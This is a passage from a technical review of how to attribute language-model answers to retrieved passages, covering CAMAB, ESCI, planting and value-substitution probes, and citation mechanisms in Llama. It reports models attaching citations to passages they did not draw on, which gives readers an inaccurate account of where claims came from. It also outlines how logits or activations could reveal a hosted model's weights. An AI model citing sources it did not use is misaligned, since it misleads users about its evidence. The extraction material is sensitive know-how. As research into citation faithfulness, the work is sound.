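4. Update the distributions with the result, then return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
5. Take the mean of each weight as the sentence's score.

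In the first round every sentence has an even chance of staying, as in ContextCite. Later prompts tend to keep the sentences that seem to help. In matrix form, with x for the list of ones and zeros (plus a one for the baseline), v for the measured score and σ² for the assumed noise, the update is

B ← B + xxᵀ/σ²  f ← f + vx/σ²  mean weights = B⁻¹f

In a case with one sentence and a known baseline score of −2, including the sentence raises the score to −0.5, an improvement of 1.5. With Pan and colleagues' noise variance of 0.01, B rises from 1 to 101 and f from 0 to 150, so the mean weight becomes 1.49 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The next weight drawn will almost certainly be positive, and the sentence will stay in every later prompt. This saves calls but provides little further information about how much the sentence matters.

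Pan and colleagues tested CAMAB on the same three datasets as ContextCite, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They report using 10,000 examples per dataset in the main text but 1,000 in the appendix. The next table shows how much the response's average log-probability per token fell after the three highest-scoring sentences were removed, for Llama on Hotpot QA.

| Calls to the model | CAMAB | Kernel SHAP |
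|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.362 |
| 40 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
| 60 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.704 |

A fall of 0.676 means the typical token becomes about half as likely. CAMAB has a large advantage at 20 calls but loses it by 100. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may do better when many calls are available. On the news summaries, CAMAB and Kernel SHAP were already almost equal at 40 calls when one or three sentences were removed.

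ContextCite reached 0.591 with 40 calls, a lower score than either. This conflicts with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that it beats Kernel SHAP, especially with few passes. It also hardly improved as the budget grew from 20 to 60 calls, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues saw gains between 32 and 256. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because LASSO needs more measurements, but the separate set-up they used for ContextCite is another possible cause, so the size of CAMAB's lead is uncertain.

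The comparison also omits leave-one-out, which would have fitted the budget in many cases. On a news article of average length, leave-one-out takes about 33 calls and is certain to find the most influential sentence. In another test, on 200 Hotpot QA questions with at most 40 sentences each, CAMAB gave the top rank to a sentence that annotators had marked 78 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for Kernel SHAP. Leave-one-out would have needed at most 41 calls there, one more than the budget. CAMAB is mainly useful for contexts with far more than 40 sentences.

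A method that makes fewer calls can still take longer if it has to run them one after another. CAMAB has to, because each prompt depends on the previous result, while ContextCite can run all of its calls at once. Pan and colleagues measured 33.9 seconds for 100 CAMAB calls and 36.9 seconds for 100 Kernel SHAP calls. With enough hardware to run the Kernel SHAP calls in parallel, their total time could fall to little more than that of a single call.

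The CAMAB paper also argues that the matrix B captures interactions between sentences, such as when two sentences can replace each other. The update formula does not support this. B grows by xxᵀ/σ² in each round, which depends only on which sentences were in the prompt. The measured scores affect B only indirectly, by changing which prompts CAMAB tries next. The paper's example is a correlation of 0.18 between the weights of two sentences on the same subject, which is weak evidence of a shared effect. Scoring the response with both sentences removed would test for such an effect directly.

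### What OpenAI's interface returns

OpenAI's interface has settings that return log-probabilities for generated tokens and up to 20 likely alternatives at each position. According to *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, requests must omit these settings unless the model's reasoning effort is "none", meaning that it generates no text for itself before it answers. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, so those two return no log-probabilities.

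The restriction is not new. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". One developer describes this error as expected for the GPT-5 series, but still received some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1.

For Astra, this rules out leave-one-out, ContextCite and CAMAB as published. A user can still delete a document and compare the new answers with the original ones. Built-in citations would not replace the missing numbers, because they are more output from the system and do not measure what happens when a passage is absent.

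Reasoning would complicate attribution even if the log-probabilities were available. With z for the reasoning text, the probability of a response is a sum over everything the model might have written first:

p(R | C, Q) = sum over z of p(z | C, Q) × p(R | C, Q, z)

Nobody can compute this sum exactly, because there are too many possible texts. Holding one reasoning text fixed gives a number that is easy to compute, but it leaves out any influence the document had on the reasoning. ContextCite can similarly miss a document's influence on a statement that follows from an earlier one.

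OpenAI's guide does not explain the restriction. One possible reason is that output probabilities can expose part of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the matrix W at the top layer turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into about 128,000 logits, so every full set of logits lies in the same 4,096-dimensional space. Someone who collects enough of these sets can find the dimension of the space, which reveals the model's width, and the space itself, which determines W up to an unknown change of coordinates.

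Full distributions are the most revealing output. Scoring supplied text one token at a time could also recover them, but collecting 4,096 distributions over 128,000 tokens would take more than 500 million requests. A host could make that impractical with usage limits that would hardly affect someone who needs 32 scores for a disputed answer. The risk of extraction is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold full distributions than to withhold response scoring.

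### Learning influence from text alone

ESCI works from a model's prompts and answers and does not need its probabilities. Rezaee and colleagues collect these texts from the model they want to study, split them into sentences and turn each sentence into a vector. They then train a network to assign each prompt-answer pair an energy, a single number that is low when the two belong together. Energies are easier to learn than probabilities because they do not have to sum to one over all possible texts.

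The training contrasts real pairs with false ones. Some false pairs contain an answer written by a person or another model, which teaches the network the target model's style. Others match part of a prompt with part of an answer to a different prompt, which teaches it how particular sentences relate. For a real pair with energy E and false pairs with energies E₁, E₂ and so on, the loss is

loss = −log [e^(−E/τ) / (e^(−E/τ) + e^(−E₁/τ) + e^(−E₂/τ) + …)]

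where τ is a constant. With τ at 1, a real pair at −2 and three false pairs at 0, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. Lowering the energy of the real pair reduces the loss further.

A second network, the interpreter, then learns to select the prompt sentences that matter for a chosen answer sentence. Its training rewards low energy between the answer sentence and the selected prompt sentences, and high energy between the answer sentence and the unselected ones. It also penalizes selecting too many sentences.

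Both kinds of false pair were necessary. Rezaee and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash write 500 tests in which the network had to prefer a relevant prompt sentence to one that was merely on the same topic. Training only on style gave 57 per cent accuracy, close to guessing. Training only on sentence relations gave 84 per cent, but the interpreter failed to learn from the resulting network. Training on a mixture of the two gave 95 per cent.

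Generating ESCI's training data takes 20,000 calls to the target model, after which explanations need no calls. Rezaee and colleagues compare this with LIME, an older method that fits a simple equation to random changes in the input and takes 1,000 calls per prompt. ESCI needs fewer total calls than LIME after 20 prompts. But their prompts average about 15 sentences, so removing each sentence once and generating one new answer each time takes only 16 calls per prompt. Compared with that method, ESCI needs fewer calls only after 1,250 prompts. If each removal needs 100 answers to detect a small effect, the threshold falls to 13 prompts. The threshold therefore depends mainly on how precise the alternative has to be.

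Rezaee and colleagues tested ESCI on biographies that a model wrote from a list of facts. They gave the model only the selected facts and measured how much of the target sentence remained in its new text, then did the same with only the unselected facts. The difference between the two is the faithfulness gap. The next table shows the gap for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first column uses a classifier to judge whether the new text implies the target sentence. The second uses the target sentence's log-probability, rescaled so that the full prompt scores 1 and an empty one scores 0.

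| Way of selecting facts | Gap by implication | Gap by log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.421 |
| Matching similar strings | 0.060 | 0.725 |
| Asking Llama which facts mattered | 0.066 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.180 |

ESCI clearly beats random selection and also beats Llama's own explanations. Rezaee and colleagues say it beats the target model's self-explanations in general, but for Gemma-2-9B the implied gap is larger for the model's own explanations (0.289) than for ESCI (0.228).

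ESCI does worse in the second column, where plain string matching has a gap almost six times as large. Rezaee and colleagues prefer the first measure, partly because log-probabilities favour methods that use them to choose sentences. That bias cannot explain the result for string matching, which uses no probabilities. String matching may have gained by selecting more facts, because selecting the whole prompt would by definition give a perfect gap of 1. Without the number of facts each method selected, it is difficult to say how much of its lead is real.

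Rezaee and colleagues describe ESCI as observational attribution and do not claim that it models causes. This matters for citations because a network that has learned which sentences belong together may detect the sentences that support an answer rather than those that influenced it. During training, the target model can be queried with shortened prompts so that ESCI learns what changes when sentences are missing, but Rezaee and colleagues found this step optional on standard benchmarks. ESCI's selections are best treated as candidates for removal tests.

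### Running an open model, or borrowing one

Open weights remove the restrictions of a hosted interface, but someone has to run the model. At two bytes per parameter, storing the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes of memory, one fifth of the 80 gigabytes on a graphics processor like the one Pan and colleagues used. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes and needs at least two of these processors, and one with 400 billion takes 800 gigabytes and needs at least ten. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces computation but saves little memory, because different tokens use different parameters.

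Storing each parameter in four bits cuts these figures to a quarter but changes the model slightly. An effect measured in the compressed version may have a different size in the original, and the experimenter cannot tell without running some tests on both.

Computing gradients requires additional memory. The attention weights stored for a backward pass over 3,000 tokens take 18 gigabytes in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 92 gigabytes in the 70-billion-parameter version, on top of the parameters. Rezaee and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge a free cloud service for providing two 16-gigabyte processors. That is plenty for ESCI's attribution network, which has about 181 million parameters, but an 8-billion-parameter model alone would fill one of these processors.

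Researchers can patch a model that is too large for their own computers by running the experiment remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service in the United States, runs open-weight models on shared machines. Researchers use a programming library called nnsight to specify which activations to save or replace, and the service runs the experiment and sends back the results.

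Sending the experiment to the model also avoids moving large amounts of data. For one prompt of 3,000 tokens, the vectors between the layers of Llama-3.1-8B take about 790 megabytes. A patching experiment needs only one number from each run, the final difference between the bracket and full-stop logits.

A company could give outside evaluators the same kind of access to a closed model, but letting them read unlimited activations would come close to handing over the weights. Many of a transformer's components multiply a vector by a fixed matrix. Someone who could read enough of the vectors going in and coming out could solve for the matrix, just as two equations determine two unknowns. For a matrix that takes 4,096 numbers, 4,096 linearly independent input vectors and their outputs are enough.

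The company would reveal far less if it returned only the effect of each patch on a chosen output. For the citation decision, an evaluator could send 100 prompt pairs and a list of 1,056 components, and receive 105,600 changes in the bracket preference. The company would have to run the passes, and the evaluator would have to trust that it ran them correctly, perhaps after checking the same software on an open model.

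## Do attribution scores and citations show where a claim came from?

Two tests of where a claim came from need only text, so an experimenter can run them even on a hosted model that returns no probabilities. In both, the experimenter edits the retrieved passages, asks the same question again and compares the answers. The planting probe copies words from the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for them, to see whether the citation moves to that passage. Value substitution changes a fact in the passages to see whether the answer changes too.

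### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the planting probe on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model marks the exact words that each citation covers, typically about four tokens. In one example, the model answered "Carl Weathers" when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage as well.

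That passage names the actor but is unrelated to the film, so it cannot be the source of the answer. Wallat and colleagues take the extra citation as a sign that the model post-rationalises by looking for matching words. They planted words in three types of passage and counted only the trials in which the model repeated its original statement. In the last column of the table, the denominator is all trials.

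| Passage that received the words | Trials | Statement repeated | Planted passage cited | Share of repeats | Share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The paper's headline claim, that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness, comes from the middle row. The figure is the share of planted passages that the model cited, for the type of passage with the highest rate, after the experimenters discarded about a third of the trials. It is not the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

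Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted passages could have supplied the answers. In the 273 cases in the middle row, the model produced the statement 57 times when given only the planted passage and 111 times when given only the passages it had originally cited. The difference suggests that most planted passages did not contain the claim. But 111 out of 273 is low if the cited passages were the source of the statement, and it shows how easily an answer's wording changes with the prompt.

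### What happens without the planted words

A model might cite the altered passage even if nobody had planted anything in it. Khan and Bhuyan, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore added a control without the planted words:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, with instructions to put exactly one citation after each sentence of its answer. A program took a sentence from the answer, found the four consecutive words with the most characters, and copied them into another passage. After the model answered again, the program found the sentence in the new answer that most closely matched the original and checked which passage it cited.

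In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. The program then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the four planted words restores the original prompt, and a model that always picks the most probable token will then repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. With a hosted model whose answers vary from run to run, an experimenter would have to measure the control rate. For passages from unrelated questions, Khan and Bhuyan measured it, and the model cited the passage without the planted words in 5 of 1,987 trials.

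The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. The model cites these passages somewhere in the new answer 79 to 90 per cent of the time with the planted words and 100 per cent of the time without them, because the experimenters selected passages that the answer already cited. The high rate with planted words therefore does not by itself show severe post-rationalisation. Counting only citations for the sentence that supplied the words gives attributable rates of 11 to 20 per cent.

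The next table gives the attributable rates, in per cent, for relevant but uncited passages. The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

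Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's results on Wikipedia as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That rate fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is one in eleven.

Wallat and colleagues also used Natural Questions and found 57 per cent, compared with Khan and Bhuyan's 14 per cent. The studies differ in model, choice of words and counting method, so it is hard to say what caused the gap. The citation format probably contributed. Command R+ can add the planted passage to a list of citations, while a model that may cite only one passage per sentence has to drop the original to cite the planted one.

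### Does training for correct answers help?

The other three columns show results for search agents, which are models trained to search for documents and answer from them. Their developers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when a program found that its final answer matched a reference answer. The reward did not depend on whether the citations were faithful. Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' searching and gave every model the same five passages for each question.

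Eleven of the twelve differences from the base model could be due to chance. The exception is R-Search on RAGTruth, where the rate was 3 points higher. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that this kind of training does not make citations more faithful.

The experiment rules out only a large improvement from training. It could reliably detect a difference of about 7 points, which is half of the base model's rate of unfaithful citations on Natural Questions and more than its rate on RAGTruth. Training could have removed a third of the unfaithful citations without the experiment detecting it. The models also answered different sets of questions. Search-R1 declined to answer 42 per cent of Natural Questions, compared with 30 per cent for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

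The probe needs little hardware. The whole study ran on free graphics processors from Kaggle, a data-science website, in 48 jobs that produced 36,690 scored records. Measuring the control for unrelated passages took about 10 hours of processor time.

### What a moved citation means

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that their results could have another explanation. Once the planted passage contains the words of a claim, the model may cite it only because it was instructed to answer from the passages. The Heath Ledger example could be explained this way, because a text about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" hints at the answer. The Nixon passage is a clearer case. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often each explanation applies. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a preference for that position could affect the rate.

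Even when matching words clearly cause the model to cite a particular document, the answer may still have come from a document in the prompt. The passage about Heath Ledger was in the prompt both times, so the model could have taken the name from it and then attached the wrong citation number. The planting probe therefore tests whether a citation reliably marks the source of an answer, but it cannot establish that the answer came from memory.

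### Changing the fact

Abbas and colleagues test for memory directly:

1. Find a number, usually a year, that occurs in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
2. Replace it with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the new answer contains the false number, label the claim as coming from the passages. If it contains the original number, label it as coming from memory. Discard the case if it contains neither.

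When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, and cited two of the passages. The answer is false, but the year came from the passages. When the passages gave 1866 for the Seljuk Empire, the same model wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two passages, although neither still contained 1037.

The method goes back to *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which replaced names as well as numbers. In one example, the passage is changed so that the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answers "Germany". Longpre and colleagues divided the number of original answers by the total number of original and substituted answers. Abbas and colleagues calculate their rate the same way.

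On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for longer answers, Abbas and colleagues found these rates:

| Model | Claims from memory | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9 |
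| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4 |

The rate rises with model size within the Qwen family, and Longpre and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model van Dort and Heuss studied, has the highest rate, almost twice that of the Qwen model of similar size.

The four largest models attached a citation to 89 to 100 per cent of the claims they made from memory, about the same share as for claims they took from passages. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no evidence that the model used a document.

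Planting and substitution can give different rates for the same model and dataset. On QAMPARI, 9.1 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's citations followed planted words, but 2.4 per cent of its testable claims came from memory. The experiments used different prompts, and the 2.4 per cent figure is based on just three claims. The two rates are compatible anyway, because a model can take a fact from one passage and cite another.

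### The size of the edit

The rates in the table come from moving years by 18 to 40. Abbas and colleagues also tried smaller and larger changes on two models:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects an impossible date shows good judgement, but the protocol labels its answer as coming from memory. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found the same pattern in *ClashEval*, using 1,294 questions and several older models. In one example, a medical reference gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine as 30 milligrams, while GPT-4o answered 20 without the document. The model answered 45 when they changed the document's figure to 45, but went back to 20 when they changed it to 300.

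Abbas and colleagues therefore describe their measure as resistance to contradicting evidence, which indicates where a claim came from only when the false value is plausible. The smallest edits come closest to meeting this condition, so 4.6 and 8.5 per cent are better estimates for these two models than the default figures. The rate also depends on the prompt, since adding four worked examples of the citation format raised it from 5.4 to 12.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

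If one date in a text about the iPhone is changed, the text will still mention other products and events of the time, which may lead the model to doubt the new date. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two groups of earlier experiments. In one, models kept their own answer 47 per cent of the time after a simple swap of names. In the other, they followed fluent false passages 96 per cent of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the false evidence. The experiments also used different models, but models might well keep their own answer less often when the passage is rewritten to fit the false value than when only one detail is changed.

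### The original value in the title

Abbas and colleagues at first edited only the body of each passage, not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the protocol labelled such answers as coming from memory. The problem was discovered when people judged a sample of 97 answers without seeing the labels. They disagreed with 18 of the labels, 15 of them for this reason.

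Editing the titles and excluding values that occur in the question lowered the rates considerably:

| Model | Dataset | First protocol | Corrected protocol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% | 1.4 |

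Abbas and colleagues say the error roughly doubled the rates. On QAMPARI, it multiplied the rate by almost seven. Before the correction, the rates were similar enough across datasets to seem like a stable finding.

### Answers that fit neither label

Some answers contain both the false value from the passages and the one the model learned in training. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5-14B gave that year but added that the dates seemed too high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues found 140 cases in which this model gave both values and objected to the source. The other five models produced six such cases in total.

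These cases count as coming from the passages, because the answer reports the false value. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3 to 20 per cent, and counting them as memory would raise it to 47 per cent. Human judges who saw a sample of this model's answers often preferred the label "memory" when the model had objected. Both sources clearly affected these answers, so neither label fits well.

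Newer models may produce more answers that don't fit a two-label test. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models false documents on subjects where the models had answered correctly without help. About a third of the answers to multiple-choice questions mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the answer, so a model may have noticed the error even if its answer follows the document without comment. When asked to write something based on the false document, GPT-5.4 tended to comply and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. Either response would be hard to classify with only two labels.

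The protocol also discards 19 to 24 per cent of cases because the answer contains neither value. For Qwen2.5-14B, about 125 of 545 cases were unlabelled. The share of answers that came from memory would be 10 per cent if none of these did and 33 per cent if all of them did.

Finally, the test covers only claims with numbers. An editable number appeared in about 70 per cent of the ASQA answers, but in only 16.5 per cent of the answers on ELI5, which asks for long explanations, and 21.8 per cent of those on QAMPARI. The number may also be incidental to the question. When asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B named Jerry Reed and gave the film's date as 1977, although the passages had 1952. The label "memory" applies to the date, but the actor's name may have come from a passage.

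### Can a score detect claims from memory?

Abbas and colleagues used their labels to compare ten methods that score a claim without editing the passages and querying the model again. They report AUROC, which Dassen and colleagues call AUC. If each claim from memory is paired with each claim from the passages, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the method rates the claim from memory as more suspicious. Qwen2.5-7B produced 35 claims from memory and 391 from the passages, giving 13,685 pairs. A method with an AUROC of 0.779 ranks about 10,660 of them correctly, while guessing would rank about half correctly.

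| What the method measures | Mean AUROC, six models |
|---|---|
| Divergence at the disputed number, with and without passages | 0.789 |
| Change in entropy at the disputed number | 0.788 |
| ConSens: perplexity of the text with and without passages | 0.699 |
| Sufficiency of the cited passage | 0.674 |
| Sentence log-probability with and without passages | 0.669 |
| Leave-one-out, summed over passages | 0.615 |
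| Leave-one-out, largest score | 0.613 |
| Necessity of the cited passage | 0.594 |
| Entailment by a passage | 0.514 |
| TrustMargin: a likelihood margin between memory and passages | 0.462 |

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and perplexity measures how improbable a text is per token. The best two methods score only the disputed number. A score for the whole sentence averages over about a dozen tokens, most of which do not depend on where the number came from.

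ContextCite, which fits a linear equation to the effects of random deletions, is not in the table because Abbas and colleagues ran it on only one model. With 64 deletions per claim on Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.507, no better than guessing. The 95 per cent interval, 0.413 to 0.605, includes leave-one-out's score of 0.541 on the same claims, so the result doesn't show that ContextCite is worse. Measuring the change in entropy scored 0.779.

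The entailment classifiers must have failed to notice changed numbers. The edits in this experiment had removed the original number from every passage, which contradicts Abbas and colleagues' explanation that the models cited passages that agreed with their answers. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory had its number in the cited passage, compared with 96.5 per cent of the cited claims it took from passages. Searching the cited passage for the number would have reached an AUROC of about 0.98. A better classifier would do well in this experiment but would still miss post-rationalisation in ordinary prompts.

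### Contribution and origin

Leave-one-out and ContextCite measure how much a passage contributes to the probability of a claim. A large contribution does not mean that the claim came from the passage, and a small one does not mean that it came from memory. Suppose a model gives each of two claims a probability of 0.99 when all the passages are present:

| | Without one passage | Without any passage | Leave-one-out score | Effect of removing all |
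|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A: the model half remembers it, and one passage states it | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Claim B: the model does not know it, and three passages state it | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 |

Claim B must have come from the passages, but its leave-one-out score is much lower than claim A's because removing any one passage still leaves two copies of the fact. Removing all the passages at once correctly ranks claim B above claim A.

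A passage can also contribute to an answer without containing the fact. A text about the founder of the Seljuk Empire might help the model recall 1037 even if the text gives no date. Abbas and colleagues point out that deleting a passage removes its support for every possible answer, whereas substitution makes the model choose between two. Their results show that contribution is a poor guide to a claim's origin, not that ContextCite measures contribution badly.

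### Knowledge and use

The methods that compare the model's predictions with and without the passages have a different weakness. Suppose the model gives the correct year a probability of 0.99 when it has the passages. If it would give that year 0.95 from memory, and one alternative 0.05, the passages reduce the entropy by only about 0.14 nats. If it would have spread its guesses evenly across 20 possible years, they reduce it by about 2.9 nats. A small reduction shows that the model already knew the year, but the model may still have read the year in the passages.

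Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 claims and could not for 205. In the first group, 13.2 per cent of claims came from memory, compared with 2.9 per cent in the second, so the model's ability to produce the number without passages is a useful predictor of whether a claim came from memory. But within the first group, the AUROC of the entropy measure fell from 0.776 to 0.651.

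The substitution test is also inconclusive for the other 191 claims that the model knew. The model followed the edited passage, so the protocol labels these claims as coming from the passages, but in the original prompt the number could have come from either the passage or memory. These claims make up 45 per cent of the total, so the share of original answers that came from memory could be much higher than 8.2 per cent. The protocol can also wrongly label a claim as coming from memory, because a model may rely on a passage that agrees with what it knows but reject the same passage after an edit.

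The model's confidence while it answers cannot replace the comparison, because a supporting passage makes the model confident whether or not it could have stated the fact without it. In five of the six models, neither the entropy nor the log-probability of the number separated the two kinds of claim better than chance when the passages were in the prompt.

### Using the score in practice

Measuring the change in entropy takes two forward passes, one with the passages and one without. Abbas and colleagues describe this as roughly a hundred times more efficient than editing the passages and generating a new answer. That is plausible if you count passes, but by the rule used earlier, each approach takes about 50 trillion operations for an 8-billion-parameter model, a 3,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer. Measuring entropy mainly saves waiting time, because the model does not have to generate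 the answer token by token.

The published scores also apply only when the disputed number is identified in advance. When the detector had to examine every number in an answer and pick the most suspicious one, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

Few claims come from memory, so even a fairly good ranking produces many false warnings. At best, 45 per cent of the flagged claims really came from memory. If missing such a claim is c times as harmful as a false warning, flagging is worthwhile only when

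precision > 1 / (1 + c)

If missing a claim is as harmful as wrongly flagging one, the threshold is 0.5, and no model reached it. If missing a claim is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.25. Flagging then reduces the total harm by 32 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B, 7 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, but doesn't reduce it for the other three models.

Abbas and colleagues tested only methods that use the text or the output probabilities. The model's activations might show whether it read a fact or recalled it when both would have led to the same answer, a case neither editing test can settle.

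## What is known about how a model decides to cite?

Van Dort and Heuss searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the components that make it open a citation bracket after an answer. They presented the result at the 2026 European Conference on Information Retrieval and call it the first mechanistic account of that decision. By early October 2026 there seemed to be no published replication or follow-up, so the account rests on a single set of experiments.

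### One template, two documents

The questions come from PopQA, a dataset of short questions about single facts, whose answers a program can easily check. For each question, van Dort and Heuss made a short document containing the answer and a distractor document without it. They drew the distractors at random from factual sentences with the same structure, the same type of relation, and the same number of tokens in the subject and object. For the Kampala prompt, a distractor would be something like "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya". This matching lines up the two prompts token by token, so an activation at any position in one can replace the activation at the same position in the other.

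To reduce noise in the bracket preference, van Dort and Heuss kept only prompts that shared one sentence template and on which the model clearly preferred the bracket when given the relevant document and the full stop when given the distractor. This excluded every prompt on which the model ignored a relevant document or cited an irrelevant one. The components they found are therefore those involved when the model decides correctly, in that one template. They later used some of these failures as a test.

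They patched the whole residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, restoring and corrupting activations. They patched individual positions only where the two runs differ, since copying an identical activation changes nothing.

### A repeated name

In the first stage that van Dort and Heuss propose, the MLP in layer 0 enriches the representation of the word "Uganda" in the document, and later layers pass this on to the same word in the question. They compare the process to the detection of repeated names in GPT-2.

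The question is worded identically in both runs, so any difference between the activations at the second "Uganda" must have come from the document through attention. Copying the activation from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. So by the time the model has processed the question, that position holds information about the document that affects the bracket several tokens later.

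The result for layer 0 is less informative. In the distractor run, the word at the first position is a different name, such as "Kenya". The layer-0 MLP receives little more than the word's own vector, so copying its output from the relevant run is almost the same as changing the word back to "Uganda". A large effect therefore shows that the name matters, which the difference between the documents already implied, but not that the MLP adds anything to the name.

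Van Dort and Heuss interpret the activation at the second "Uganda" as a flag that the name appears in the document. They conclude that citation relies heavily on shallow heuristics such as this match, rather than deeper use of the document's content. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* found that copying words into a passage could move a citation there, which fits that conclusion, but it did not examine the model's components.

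The choice of distractors makes the conclusion hard to test. If one document gives the capital of Uganda and the other the capital of Kenya, both are about capitals, so patching would miss a component that checks for this. The country name is also all that makes one document relevant and the other irrelevant, so a careful human reader would rely on it too. Exposing a shallow heuristic would require a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

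The patches also don't establish that the activation holds only a flag. In "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the country comes last, so its representation can include information from everything before it, including the name of the capital. Attention could then carry the whole fact to the second "Uganda". Whether the activation held a flag meaning "this name occurred before" or the document's answer to the question, restoring it would bring back the citation. If it held the answer, the citation would depend on the document's content.

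### Easy to disrupt, hard to induce

The second stage consists of many attention heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20, each with a moderate effect. One of the most important is L15H8, head 8 in layer 15. When van Dort and Heuss corrupted its output in the relevant run, more than 60 per cent of the citation behaviour disappeared. Restoring a single head in the distractor run typically recovered only 10 to 30 per cent.

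These percentages are shares of the gap in the bracket preference, not shares of prompts. If the preference is again 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the distractor, the gap is 6. A loss of 60 per cent then lowers the preference from 4 to 0.4, and the bracket is still about 1.5 times as likely as the full stop. A recovery of 30 per cent raises it from −2 to −0.2, and the full stop is still slightly more likely. In this example, neither patch would change what the model writes if it always picks the more likely token.

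If the heads' contributions simply added up, corrupting a head and restoring it would move the preference by the same amount. Van Dort and Heuss take the difference as a sign that several conditions have to hold together, like the inputs of an AND gate. A partly joint mechanism can be written as

score = 0.2A + 0.35B + 0.45AB

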